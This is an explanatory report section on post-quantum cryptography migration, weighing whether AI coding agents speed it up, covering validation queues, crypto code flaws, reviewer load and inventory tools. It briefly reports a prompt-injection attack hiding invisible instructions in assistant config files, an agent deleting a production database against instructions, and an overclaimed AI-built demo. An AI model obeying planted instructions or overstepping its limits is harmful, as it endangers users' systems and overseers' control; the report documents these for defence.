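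| Who has to upgrade | Support for post-quantum key exchange | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers and apps that people use to reach Cloudflare | 73% of human connections | December 2026 |
| The 100,000 most popular websites | 39% | September 2025 |
| Customers' own servers behind Cloudflare | 3.7% | October 2025 |

The 73% figure comes from GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), and the two older figures come from Cloudflare. Part of the difference is due to the dates, since support is rising everywhere, but most of it is probably due to how many people have to act. A few companies make nearly all browsers and update them automatically, while the servers behind Cloudflare have many owners. Cloudflare began offering those servers post-quantum connections in September 2023, but two years later fewer than one in 25 could accept one.

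Equipment between the two ends of a connection can also delay migration. Google first tried post-quantum key exchange in its Chrome browser in 2016, and in a joint trial with Cloudflare in 2018 a small but significant share of connections broke. The larger keys had pushed the browser's opening message past the size of one network packet. The protocol allows longer messages, but hardly anyone had sent one, and some firewalls and load balancers couldn't handle them because their makers had assumed nobody would. Cloudflare calls this problem protocol ossification, meaning that any flexibility nobody uses is probably broken somewhere. Chrome's engineers had to approach the makers of the faulty products one by one, and did not turn the feature on by default for desktop computers until March 2024. Cloudflare estimates that Chrome could have done so about five years earlier without these faults.

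Correcting one firewall's code would have been a small job, even in 2018. Fixing the affected firewalls took years because many companies had to learn of the problem and release a fix, and then their customers had to install it.

Private connections between organisations need more coordination, because there may be no automatic fallback. *Planning a Post-Quantum Migration for Enterprise Java* (Eisele, 2026) follows an invented employee record from a benefits website to an insurer's archive. The website's staff can upgrade the connection to the browser themselves, but the nightly file to the insurer also depends on whoever runs the program that opens it at the other end. For signatures, Eisele points out that the signer can't switch to the new kind until the last system supports it. If the insurer sends signed payment instructions to a bank, which passes them to an auditor, the auditor's software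 may determine when all three can switch.

Cloudflare (2026) points out that once the old algorithms are off, organisations also have to replace the passwords and access tokens that passed through the old connections. On the open web, servers often cannot refuse old software. In a set of slides, Cloudflare cryptographer Westerbaan described a long tail of clients and servers that will never update but still need support.

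### Validation, change windows and budgets

To get a FIPS 140-3 certificate, a vendor sends its product to an accredited laboratory, which tests it and reports to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program. The programme's reviewers then decide whether to issue the certificate. Regenscheid describes the programme as a way to inform federal purchasing decisions. A certificate covers particular versions, so a vendor that changes its cryptographic code to add ML-DSA needs another review.

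Faster coding gets a vendor into this queue sooner but does not speed up the reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 240 products are waiting and the reviewers finish 20 a month. A new arrival waits 12 months. If agents help vendors submit products faster and the queue doubles to 480, the wait becomes 24 months unless the reviewers also speed up. Cloudflare expected a similar delay for website certificates. The companies that issue them keep their signing keys in hardware security modules, which need post-quantum support and then an audit. Cloudflare predicted that audits would be the bottleneck for the first companies to move, because so many vendors would submit products after NIST published its standards.

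The insurer might also allow changes to its payment system on only four weekends a year, and none while it closes its annual accounts. If an agent finishes the work the day after one of those weekends, the change still has to wait for the next one. A new signing device has to be budgeted for, and someone has to estimate its cost first. Some US federal agencies lack a process for working out such costs, according to GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026). GAO completed a confidential version of the report in September 2025, so some agencies may have improved since.

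### Why signatures lag behind key exchange

These delays affect signatures most. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, found that vendors were shipping post-quantum key exchange while signatures lagged, according to Ivezic's *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (2026). Cloudflare thinks the US executive order's extra year for signatures accurately reflects what is available. DigiCert, which sells website certificates, reports in *The Quantum Execution Gap* (2026) that only 7% of its survey respondents had deployed quantum-safe or hybrid certificates on a meaningful scale.

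One reason is the number of signatures in a web connection. When a browser first visits Cloudflare's own site, the server sends five signatures and two public keys. A certificate authority signs an intermediate certificate, the holder of that certificate signs the site's certificate, and the server signs the opening exchange with the browser. Two public logs, which let anyone spot wrongly issued certificates, add a signature each. With ML-DSA-44, a post-quantum signature scheme, five signatures of 2,420 bytes each and two keys of 1,312 bytes each total 14,724 bytes. Cloudflare puts the increase at about 15 kB.

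The extra signatures are small beside the pictures on a typical web page, but many connections carry very little data. On half of the new connections Cloudflare measured, the server sent about 8 kB or less in total, and the signatures would more than double that. In a 2021 experiment, Cloudflare artificially enlarged its certificates and found that some browsers and network equipment rejected anything above 10 kB. At 9 kB, the opening exchange took about 15% longer. The Chrome team has set itself a limit of 10% on this slowdown, and post-quantum key exchange has already added 4%.

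Waiting for a better algorithm would not help much. Cloudflare's *ML-DSA will have to do* calls ML-DSA the best all-round signature scheme among the current standards, despite its drawbacks. Cloudflare did not expect NIST to standardise any of the newer candidates before 2028.

Engineers at Cloudflare and Google are trying to send fewer signatures by using Merkle Tree Certificates. An authority puts a large number of certificates into a log, hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. It signs only that final hash. To show that its certificate is in the log, a website sends the neighbouring hashes along the path to the final hash, and the browser uses them to recompute it. For a million certificates, this takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The browser can fetch the signed final hash separately and reuse it for many sites, so the server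 only has to make one signature during the connection.

Cloudflare has completed a pilot with Chrome and plans to issue its first such certificates early in 2027. But the IETF was still working on the standard in December 2026, and GeekRadar notes that Cloudflare needs approval before Chrome will trust its certificates. So even a company with working software and a willing browser maker has to wait for other people's decisions.

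### What three organisations found

One published migration suggests the opposite. In *Don't Get Entangled in PQC*, the Dutch research institute TNO describes one of the first post-quantum migrations of a commercial cryptographic product, which it carried out with the bank ABN AMRO. The software, built in-house, sets up encrypted channels between computers. The team planned to find every reference to RSA and elliptic curves and add three post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, as alternatives.

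Adding the algorithms was easy, because the external library Bouncy Castle already had them. The team then searched the source code for anything that depended on the details of RSA and found such code throughout the product. Supporting even one more algorithm meant changing hundreds of files, many by hand. The documentation was lacking, and the original developers were no longer available. Those developers had followed good practice, but they had expected to need only a few algorithms and had designed the database layouts and test set-ups to match. In the end the team restructured the code so that the business functions no longer referred to particular algorithms.

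The team changed 3,918 of about 164,000 lines (2.4%), spread across 293 of the 2,227 Java files. That is about one file in eight, with an average of about 13 changed lines in each. Supporters of agents have this kind of scattered, tedious work in mind, and for this product the code was clearly the hard part.

TNO's account stops once the software can support new algorithms, though. It does not cover partners, certificates or switching off RSA, and TNO does not say how long the work took. The team could also migrate only one of the product's two key agreement methods, because it found no efficient post-quantum replacement for the other.

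Cloudflare began preparing in 2019 and turned on post-quantum key exchange for its customers' websites in 2022. In 2023 it asked every engineering team to stop what it was doing, list the connections and data its products protected, and upgrade them. Cloudflare calls this by far the biggest job of its migration to date. Most of the upgrades were simple, and many teams found that an ordinary software update had already done the job, but they still needed time to establish that. Two years later, a long tail of internal connections still needed upgrading. Cloudflare didn't upgrade the link from its WARP app, which carries users' traffic to its network, until September 2025, and it had to move the link to another protocol to do so.

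Cloudflare's teams spent most of their effort finding out what needed to change and little on changing the code. This supports the sceptics' claim that writing code is not what makes migration slow, but it is weaker evidence that agents won't help, since agents can also read code and configuration files. The teams also had the advantage of working on recent software that they controlled.

Meta has published less about its results. It says it has begun to protect significant portions of its internal traffic and that the full migration will take years of phased work, but it gives no finishing date and does not say what share of the effort went on code. Its scale for measuring progress has a separate level, "PQ-Ready", for applications that have a post-quantum version the organisation cannot yet turn on because of cost, priorities or other factors. Another level is for applications that use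 all the protection available but need a kind of post-quantum algorithm that does not exist in an efficient form. Agents could move many applications up to "PQ-Ready" quickly, but the data would be no safer until somebody switched the new versions on.

### The limit on any speed-up

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that processors can share, so the rest of the job sets a limit. The calculation for a 13-year migration in the previous section rests on the same reasoning, now known as Amdahl's law. If p is again the share of the time that goes on work agents can do, then however fast the agents become, the whole process never speeds up by a factor of more than

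1 / (1 − p)

The table applies this to an imaginary ten-year programme whose steps run one after another. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real migration.

| Share of the ten years that is code work | Agents twice as fast | Agents ten times as fast | Code work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 years | 8.2 years | 8 years |
| 40% | 8 years | 6.4 years | 6 years |
| 80% | 6 years | 2.8 years | 2 years |

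If code work takes up 40% of the ten-year programme, agents that do it ten times as fast would save 3.6 years. Doing it instantly would save only another 0.4 years and still leave six years of other work.

Campbell's projection of two to four years assumes that the steps overlap, which changes the result. If the insurer edits its code while it waits for new hardware, the migration is shorter and takes only as long as the slower of the two jobs. Agents then save time only if the code work would have finished last. With four years of code work and a six-year wait for hardware, the programme takes six years with or without agents. If the code work instead needs six years and the hardware two, agents could cut the programme to two years.

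The dispute therefore depends largely on the value of p, which TNO, Cloudflare and Meta did not publish. It must vary a good deal between systems. It was probably high for the bank's product, at least until the point where TNO's account stops, but it is close to zero for a satellite with a fixed key. It also depends on what counts as code work. In Cloudflare's 2023 push, p would be small if code work covered only editing and much larger if it included finding out which connections needed an upgrade.

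### Faster coding and slower delivery

Research on ordinary software gives some idea of how much delivery speeds up when coding does. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise as much as coding activity either.

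If both figures measured speed, then doing one part of the process 2.8 times as fast would have made the whole process 1.3 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, p, the share of the original time spent on that part, would be about 36%. This comparison is rough. The 180% is the top of a range, some of the extra coding activity may be changes of little value, and a team may put more into each release without releasing more often. But the comparison suggests that a good deal of the time between an idea and a release is spent on something other than writing code.

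Security flaws offer a closer comparison, because Jeff Wang of Cognition likened the post-quantum migration to patching. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI models have found in other people's software. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). So only about 4% of these flaws had a recorded fix.

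Some of the reports must have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger still lists as open, so the final share should be higher. Maintainers also have to check that each report is correct before changing anything. Still, sceptics expect this difficulty in a migration. An agent can produce thousands of findings or proposed changes, but someone with authority over the software then has to examine and accept each one. Many of the insurer's suppliers will be in the same position as these maintainers.

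The comparison with open-source software is imperfect because volunteers maintain much of that software, whereas a post-quantum migration has deadlines and a budget. An insurer can pay people to review changes, but it would then depend on more reviewers as well as faster agents, and reviewers who understand cryptography are scarce.

### The optimists' reply

Supporters of agents can answer that some of the time counted as waiting is spent on work that agents could help with. The insurer may need to ask 200 suppliers when their products will support ML-DSA, read the answers, and follow up with those who do not reply. It also needs test plans, which GAO found many agencies lacked. An agent can draft the questions, follow-ups and test plans, and it can propose configuration changes like the one 1Password used to upgrade its servers. Tools such as Cloudflare's CryptoLabe could also shorten searches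 like the one that occupied Cloudflare's teams in 2023. All this raises p, the share of the programme that agents can speed up.

Nobody has published figures on how much time such help saves in a migration. Drafting 200 letters in an hour could bring the first answers forward by weeks, though it would not make the suppliers reply any faster. The insurer might also learn earlier which supplier will be last, and so have more time to replace it.

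Supporters can also argue that queues shorten when people in charge want them to. The best example so far is Cloudflare, which in April 2026 planned to finish in 2029, with post-quantum authentication for visitors' connections in mid-2027. On 3 December, the day after the government's warning, Cloudflare (2026) moved the final date to 2027, and it aims to be ready to issue the new certificates by the end of March. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been briefed on the undisclosed discovery and told people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

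If Cloudflare meets its target, up to two years of its earlier timetable will have been due to its priorities rather than fixed obstacles. The company attributes the change to new urgency, not faster coding, so this is stronger evidence that deadlines speed up migration than that agents do. The target has not yet been met, and it covers only Cloudflare's own products and infrastructure, not every website or browser.

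A deadline can make others hurry as well. Cloudflare will require its critical suppliers to protect its data with PQC, which gives them a reason to release products sooner. A government could hire more reviewers for FIPS validation or accept products provisionally. Standards committees might agree on key formats sooner if their members faced the same date. But a deadline also sends everyone to the same suppliers, laboratories and auditors at once, so it shortens the wait only if they can handle more work. *NSA urges faster post-quantum cryptography rollouts amid AI advances* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks, who doubts that organisations can "run out and replace all crypto tomorrow", though he thinks they can plan to get there in the near future.

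Bargaining power also matters. Cloudflare is large enough to set terms for many of its suppliers, and it helped design the certificates it is waiting for. The insurer has one ageing signing device and a bank with thousands of other customers, so it will probably have to follow its suppliers' timetables.

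## The case against letting agents write cryptographic code

People who hold the third view accept that agents can write cryptographic code quickly, but worry that nobody will notice when it is insecure. When an agent breaks the part of the insurer's system that adds up claims, the totals come out wrong and somebody complains. But the bank will still accept every signature if an agent weakens the part that signs payments, so the system appears to work until someone forges one.

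Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward Quantum-Safe Software Engineering* that a migration tool can replace an RSA call with a correct ML-DSA call and still make the program insecure, for example by changing how long it takes to handle a secret. Zhang adds that existing tools for rewriting and testing code are not equipped for such differences. Compiling, passing tests and keeping users happy are therefore weak evidence that the code is secure. An expert has to review the code, but agents can produce it faster than experts can read it.

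Much of the published criticism does not call for a ban. *Two Clocks Are Running Out at Once* (Ugochukwu, 2026), an opinion piece, calls for mandatory human review of any AI-written cryptographic code. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents its experiments as evidence against using such code without review.

### How working code can be insecure

A program can leak secrets through its running time, power use or other physical behaviour, which cryptographers call a side channel. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan et al., 2025) describes an example in the official reference code for Kyber, the algorithm that NIST standardised as ML-KEM. Specialists had written that code carefully so that its running time would not depend on secrets. But it divided secret numbers by 3,329, and processors take longer to divide some numbers than others.

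The division was harmless in most cases because compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, usually replace division by a fixed number with multiplication. But a compiler may keep the division when a programmer asks for a smaller program, as is common for small devices. Whether the same source code leaked therefore depended on the compiler setting. Researchers recovered private keys within minutes or hours on two common small processors.

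The fix is to replace the division with a multiplication in the source code, so the compiler has no division to compile. Maintainers patched their libraries quickly, but in December 2023 *New Vulnerability Announcement on Variable Time Kyber Implementations* (Ravi, 2023) reported the same division elsewhere in several patched versions. Bernstein and colleagues later adapted Valgrind, a tool that monitors a program as it runs, to flag instructions of this kind when they operate on secret data. They ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic implementations and found further potential leaks.

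Weak or repeated randomness is just as hard to see. Many signature schemes hide the private key behind fresh random numbers, and a program that repeats those numbers can expose the key. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (Bernstein, 2026) describes a bug in the official 2017 code for Dilithium, which became ML-DSA. Two blocks of code were in the wrong order, so the program generated two secret numbers, discarded the first and used the second twice.

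Every signature the flawed software made was valid, so an interoperability test could not have caught the mistake. Known-answer tests missed it too, because the team had copied one of its two official versions from the other and both gave the same wrong answers. An outside researcher, Peter Pessl, reported the flaw, and the team warned users in 2018. Bernstein thinks a separate version in Python would very likely have exposed it. He also shows that a programmer could make the same mistake in ML-DSA today by copying a line and forgetting to update one number.

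Encryption has a similar weak point in the nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. Symbolic Software (2026) reported that hpke-rs, an encryption library, kept its message count in a 32-bit number and checked it against a limit that a 32-bit number can never reach. When the count overflowed, test builds would have stopped with an error, but production builds would have reset the count to zero and reused nonces.

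Cryptographic code must also reject bad input, and tests that use only good input don't check whether it does. In X25519, the elliptic-curve half of the common hybrid, a few public keys force the shared secret to zero, so a program should reject an all-zero result. Symbolic Software found that hpke-rs lacked this check, which takes a single comparison. A week later, Symbolic Software described another case, in which someone had commented out the correct error-handling code. AISLE, whose AI tool searches code for flaws, found a comparable gap in AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library. When a file had several signers, the code checked only the last signer's certificate, because the check was just outside the loop over signers.

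Migration can introduce errors while the old and new algorithms are both in use. If the new key exchange fails, the easiest way to keep a system running is to fall back to the old one, and the user still sees a normal connection. Manolov and colleagues call it a protocol downgrade when code lets two sides settle on a weaker algorithm without enforcing a minimum. In 2015, the Logjam attack showed that many web servers still accepted deliberately weak keys, a relic of 1990s US export rules. Attackers could force a downgrade on these servers' connections until the owners turned the weak option off.

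Agent-written code can also leak keys. Manolov and colleagues list secrets leaked through logs, error messages and debugging output, and passwords kept in memory too long. An agent debugging a failed signature may print the private key to a log and leave that line in the finished program, which works the same with or without it. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL library, showed the danger of leaving secrets in memory. A missing length check let strangers read pieces of a server's memory, which could include its private key.

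### Algorithms, library calls and everything around them

Writing a cryptographic algorithm from scratch is the riskiest job to give an agent, since that is where timing leaks and repeated randomness usually arise. Few organisations need to write their own. The TNO team, for instance, took its post-quantum algorithms from the Bouncy Castle library. The insurer could forbid its agents to write such algorithms.

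Calling a reviewed library avoids most of those flaws, but the caller can still pass the wrong values. Trail of Bits' *Carelessness versus craftsmanship in cryptography* (2026) describes two AES cipher libraries, pyaes and aes-js, that supply a default starting value for encryption if the programmer leaves it out. Programs that rely on the default therefore reuse it with the same key. Trail of Bits found many affected programs, though in a large number of them the effect on security was small. A maintainer dismissed the problem when a user raised it, and the documentation still pointed people towards the unsafe usage. An agent that learned from that documentation would probably copy it.

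The most awkward work is in the protocol and key management around the library. Somebody must decide which algorithms each side will accept, where the new keys are stored, who may use them, and what happens when a check fails. The library doesn't determine these choices for the insurer, and they may depend on an unrecorded conversation with the bank. Silent fallback and keys in logs mostly arise here. A rule against home-made algorithms removes the worst danger, but it doesn't cover the library calls and surrounding code that largely make up a legacy migration.

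### Flaws in AI-written code

Manolov and colleagues asked seven models to write short Python programs for 150 tasks, such as encrypting a message and storing it. Each task came in three versions, which encouraged shortcuts, did not mention security, or asked for best practice. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the programs and found at least one flaw in 56% to 89% of them, depending on which model wrote them. Asking for secure code lowered the rate across all models only from 74% to 72%. The models tended to avoid the mistake named in the request but make a different one.

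These rates probably overstate how often finished software would be flawed. The judge matched human experts on about 86% of a checked sample, and it counted a missing safeguard as a flaw even in a short snippet. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small model, had the lowest rate and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest, which may mean that longer programs gave the judge more code to flag.

*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) tested 240 encryption programs that three older models wrote in Rust. Only 56 compiled. The researchers' own checking tool flagged 32 of those, nearly always because the program would crash on a malformed message. Two had critical flaws. One had a key written into the source code, and the other reused a nonce. The prompt for the second had first asked the model to name the most important security requirement, which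 for this kind of encryption is never to reuse a nonce. CodeQL, a widely used general checker, found neither flaw and raised two false alarms.

Neither experiment tested the agents of late 2026, which can compile, run and correct their own code, and neither was about post-quantum migration. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* covers software in actual use, counting publicly recorded vulnerabilities that it attributes to AI tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the lab traces each flaw from the change that fixed it back to the change that introduced it, then looks for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag, and has AI agents investigate the cause. The lab had found 78 such vulnerabilities by 24 March 2026, and the magazine reports that the monthly figure rose from 6 in January to 35 in March.

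A tracker of vulnerabilities in AI-written code attributes one flaw in post-quantum code to the coding agent Devin and rates it medium. The wolfCrypt library's versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA for small ARM chips did not protect against an attacker with physical access who disturbs the chip during a calculation, which can expose key material. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the flaw, because the code works on an undisturbed chip. The attribution is automated, and the lab that runs the tracker warns that its results may contain errors. The tracker also does not count the sound code that agents wrote over the same months, so it cannot be used to determine whether they make more mistakes than people do.

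Agents can also leave out security checks that a newcomer would not know to expect. Cloudflare's *Building a serverless, post-quantum Matrix homeserver* described moving the core logic of Matrix, an open chat protocol, to Cloudflare's platform, including its cryptographic verification. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Matrix Homeserver Demo Sparks Debate over AI-Generated Code Claims* (2026), Matrix co-founder Matthew Hodgson said that the post "severely overclaimed the scope of the project". The missing features included checks on who may do what in a chat room. This was a demonstration, and experts on the protocol spotted the gaps because Cloudflare had published it. Outside experts would not see the insurer's private connection to its bank.

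### Where agents have helped

In 2025, the programmer Filippo Valsorda wrote a new implementation of ML-DSA for Go's standard library. After four days, his code could make signatures but rejected valid ones. In *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography*, he describes looking for the cause for half an hour before giving the problem to Anthropic's coding agent. Within minutes, the agent found that the code performed one step of the calculation twice, and it wrote a small test to confirm this.

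Valsorda then gave the agent the old code for two bugs he had already fixed. The first, some wrongly computed constants, had taken him an hour or two to find, and the agent found them faster. In a fresh session, after a couple of wrong turns, it also found a value that was 32 bits long instead of 32 bytes. He disclosed that Anthropic had given him a free subscription, but it had not asked him to write anything.

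Finding all three bugs is impressive, but the conditions suited the agent. The tests compared the code's output with known correct answers, so they failed when the code was wrong, and the agent could tell when it had succeeded. The 2017 Dilithium mistake, by contrast, made no test fail. Valsorda also used the agent only to find the bugs. He discarded its fix for the first one and redesigned that part of the code, and he argued that there is no need to trust an AI that only points to a bug.

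Companies have since used AI to search finished libraries for flaws. Besides the certificate gap, AISLE found a timing leak in AWS-LC, where the code that compared a security tag could stop at the first difference. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* reports seven confirmed bugs, all now fixed, in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries. All three companies sell AI tools or models, but the bugs were real. A false alarm from an agent that reads code takes an expert some time to check, while a mistake by an agent that writes code can stay in the product for years.

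### The load on reviewers

If experts have to review the code agents write, the number of available experts limits how fast a migration can go. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many changes to handle. The company coped mainly by automating review.

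| Share of code changes | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects. People revert a change when they notice a problem with it, and noticing a cryptographic flaw may take years. A 2021 analysis that Bernstein cites found that flaws in three major cryptographic libraries stayed exploitable for about five years on average, much longer than the ten months of data the company had after the order.

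Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain was not statistically significant. The insurer's reviewers might therefore get a smaller increase in code to check than this company's did, but the insurer would also save less time.

The TNO team changed 3,918 lines in one product. A specialist reviewing them carefully, at an assumed 200 lines an hour, would need about 20 hours. Fifty such products would take about 1,000 hours, or six months of one person's time. A large company that has such a specialist could manage this, and simple changes such as wider database columns would need less time. But such specialists are scarce, and they add little safety if they approve code without comment, as reviewers at the company in the study increasingly did.

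### Access to keys and live systems

An agent that only edits code does not need the insurer's real keys, because it can work on a copy of the system with throwaway ones. Later stages are harder to separate from real secrets, because someone has to generate the real ML-DSA keys, install certificates and switch over the connection to the bank. If an agent does this, any secret it reads may pass to the company that runs the model or stay in the session log. Even if the signing key stays inside a hardware security module, an agent with permission to use the module could sign a false payment.

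Outsiders may also be able to influence the agent. Ugochukwu describes a weakness that Pillar Security disclosed in March 2025. Coding assistants read configuration files that tell them how to work in a project, and an attacker could hide instructions there in invisible characters. The assistant would then write insecure code, and a reviewer who read the file would notice nothing odd. Ugochukwu recommends scanning such files for invisible characters before any assistant reads them. An agent migrating hundreds of old programs will encounter many files that nobody has checked for years.

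Agents have already damaged live systems. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's agent had deleted his project's production database after he had told it to make no changes. Replit responded by separating the development and production databases. *VibeGuard* (2026) describes a weaker example, a March 2026 release of Claude Code that accidentally included about 512,000 lines of the product's own source code. The cause was a packaging mistake. The product's lead developer had said that Claude Code wrote all his contributions, but it is unclear how far AI was to blame. Neither incident involved cryptographic keys, but they suggest that the insurer should let an agent prepare a switch-over and have a person carry it out.

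### The comparison with people

Supporters of agents reply that people make the same mistakes. Human experts wrote the code behind both KyberSlash and the Dilithium flaw. Bernstein cites the 2021 analysis for a rate of about 1.2 recorded vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines added to OpenSSL, and 0.45 for NSS, the library Firefox uses. If application code had vulnerabilities at the same rate, a change the size of TNO's would introduce two to five, even without AI. This is only a rough guide, because most of them would not be cryptographic and library code is unusual. For new code, *Bernstein Demonstrates ML-DSA Key Recovery in Under One Second* (2026) reports his estimate that a quarter of ML-DSA libraries will have severe flaws when first released.

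The insurer's alternative to an agent is also probably a few programmers with a deadline who have never used ML-DSA and whose colleagues have no time to review their work, rather than a team of cryptographers. Agents may well make fewer mistakes than those programmers. Nobody appears to have tested this by having both migrate the same system and asking independent experts to look for flaws in the results.

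The other alternative is to leave the old algorithms in place, and for key exchange there is a strong case that migrating with imperfect code is better. If an agent makes a mistake in the ML-KEM half of a hybrid, the X25519 half normally still protects the hospital connections as well as it does today. The insurer is worse off only if the mistake affects more than the ML-KEM half, for example if the code writes the final key to a log.

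Signatures are riskier. If the insurer replaces ECDSA with ML-DSA alone, a flaw in the new signing code could let someone forge payments immediately, while ECDSA signatures are safe until someone breaks elliptic curves. Bernstein recommends signing with both algorithms and having the recipient check both signatures. He estimated in June 2026 that this would leave far fewer keys open to forgery, even for some years after the first quantum attack. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding affect elliptic curves, as Cloudflare's chief executive has told people to assume, the ECDSA signature would offer less protection than Bernstein estimated.

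## Can agents find the cryptography in old systems?

A migration starts with an inventory, because nobody can rank, replace or test cryptography without knowing where it is. The insurer cannot apply Mosca's inequality to a system until it knows which algorithm protects which data. An inventory also helps an organisation work out which data attackers may be recording now, according to *Quantum-Readiness* (2023), a factsheet from CISA, the NSA and NIST. Campbell expects agents to cut the inventory phase from months of work to days.

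*Post-Quantum Discovery as a Governance Capability* (Zelenovic, Taghizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for cryptography at a large European company that runs postal, digital identity and payment services. Programmers, infrastructure teams, cloud teams and suppliers each controlled part of the encryption, and nobody was responsible for all of it. Some of it was in libraries and purchased equipment, where staff could not easily see it. The company found good evidence of what modern systems used but much less for legacy systems, so it marked each finding as high, medium or low confidence.

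One sample entry in the company's register is a mainframe that settles payments in batches. It uses RSA and some custom cryptography, the supplier is unclear and confidence is low. The company estimated that migrating it would take seven years, and the first task was to find someone to own the system. The company's scoring formula adds 0.4 times a criticality score, 0.4 times an exposure score and 0.2 times a penalty for weak evidence, so a system moves up the list when the company knows little about it. The mainframe scores 2.8, the maximum, while a store of customers' identity records that is just as critical and exposed, but well documented, scores 2.4.

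### What each kind of search misses

*Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them* (Näther and Hirsch, 2026) divides the things to look for into secret values such as keys, structured files such as certificates, and places where code or settings use cryptography. The insurer has all of these, as well as a key inside a hardware device and payment software that belongs to a vendor. It may have lost the source code for some old programs and kept only the compiled versions.

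The simplest method is to search the source code for words such as "RSA". This works in any language, including COBOL, but it also flags comments and documentation. It misses programs that call the cryptographic library through a wrapper routine with an ordinary name like SIGNPAY.

Static analysis examines the structure of code without running it, so it can distinguish a real function call from a comment. But each tool handles only certain languages, and many cannot identify the algorithm a program uses if its name is read from a settings file at runtime. Näther and Hirsch's scanner, Crypsy, has this second limitation. It finds and assesses cryptography using 214 rules and no AI.

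The researchers who built Crypsy tested it on a benchmark with 197 known uses of cryptography. Its precision, the share of its findings that were correct, was 87%. Its recall, the share of known uses it found, was 66%. Most of the misses were differences in counting, for example where the answer key listed several calls on one encryption object and Crypsy reported the object once. Without those, recall was 84%. On the part written in the programming language Go, Crypsy found 62 of 70 uses, while CBOMkit, an established open-source tool, found 38. The researchers also made the benchmark, which may have favoured their tool, although they wrote the answer key independently of it.

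Crypsy then scanned 57,610 files from ten live services in under six minutes and found 370 cryptographic components, 52 of which need post-quantum replacements. So scanning modern source code is already fast without AI. If discovery takes a large company 6 to 18 months, as Campbell estimates, most of that time probably goes to getting access to systems, finding their owners, questioning suppliers and interpreting the results. An agent could help most with interpreting the results.

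Where only the compiled program survives, a binary scanner can look for the names of library functions or for number tables that particular algorithms use. Developers often strip out the names, and *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* (2026) explains that name-based scanners then fail. It also notes that current scanners look only for vulnerable algorithms, so they cannot confirm that a migrated program contains ML-KEM. Binary analysis still works at scale on some software. In *Assessing and Enhancing Quantum Readiness in Mobile Apps*, Strauss, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) used it on more than 4,000 Android apps and found no post-quantum cryptography in production.

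Language models may eventually do better on compiled code. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) tested models on 432 puzzles that required working out what a cryptographic program did without its source code. Human experts scored 92.19 points and were still ahead of the models in April 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so that lead may have shrunk.

Network scanning records the opening messages of connections, which show the algorithms actually in use, even where the documentation differs. It misses signatures stored in databases, encrypted backups and jobs that run once a year. Scanning can also disrupt live systems, so the European company scanned in stages, starting with its most critical services.

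Certificate lists are the most precise source because each certificate includes its algorithm and key length. But many keys have no certificate, and the European company had no single list because several authorities issued its certificates.

People often have to add suppliers' products and hardware to the list by hand. US agencies must report nine items about each vulnerable system, and CISA's *Strategy for Migrating to Automated Post-Quantum Cryptography Discovery and Inventory Tools* (2024) found that automated tools could collect at most three of them. One item the tools can't collect is how long the data needs protection, which is x in Mosca's inequality. Scanners can't find that in the code, but an agent might find it in a retention policy.

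### The cryptographic bill of materials

An organisation needs a common format to combine results from different tools. The best-known format for a cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) is part of CycloneDX, an open standard for listing software components. The table shows the main fields of an example entry for an RSA signature, taken from CycloneDX's *Cryptographic Algorithm*.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
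|---|---|---|
| name | SHA512withRSA | Hashes the message with SHA-512, then signs the hash with RSA |
| assetType | algorithm | Other entries describe certificates, protocols or keys |
| primitive | signature | The kind of cryptographic job |
| parameterSetIdentifier | 512 | Here, the length of the hash in bits |
| certificationLevel | none | No FIPS 140 or similar certificate |
| cryptoFunctions | sign, verify | What the program can do with it |
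| nistQuantumSecurityLevel | 0 | Meets none of NIST's levels of quantum resistance |

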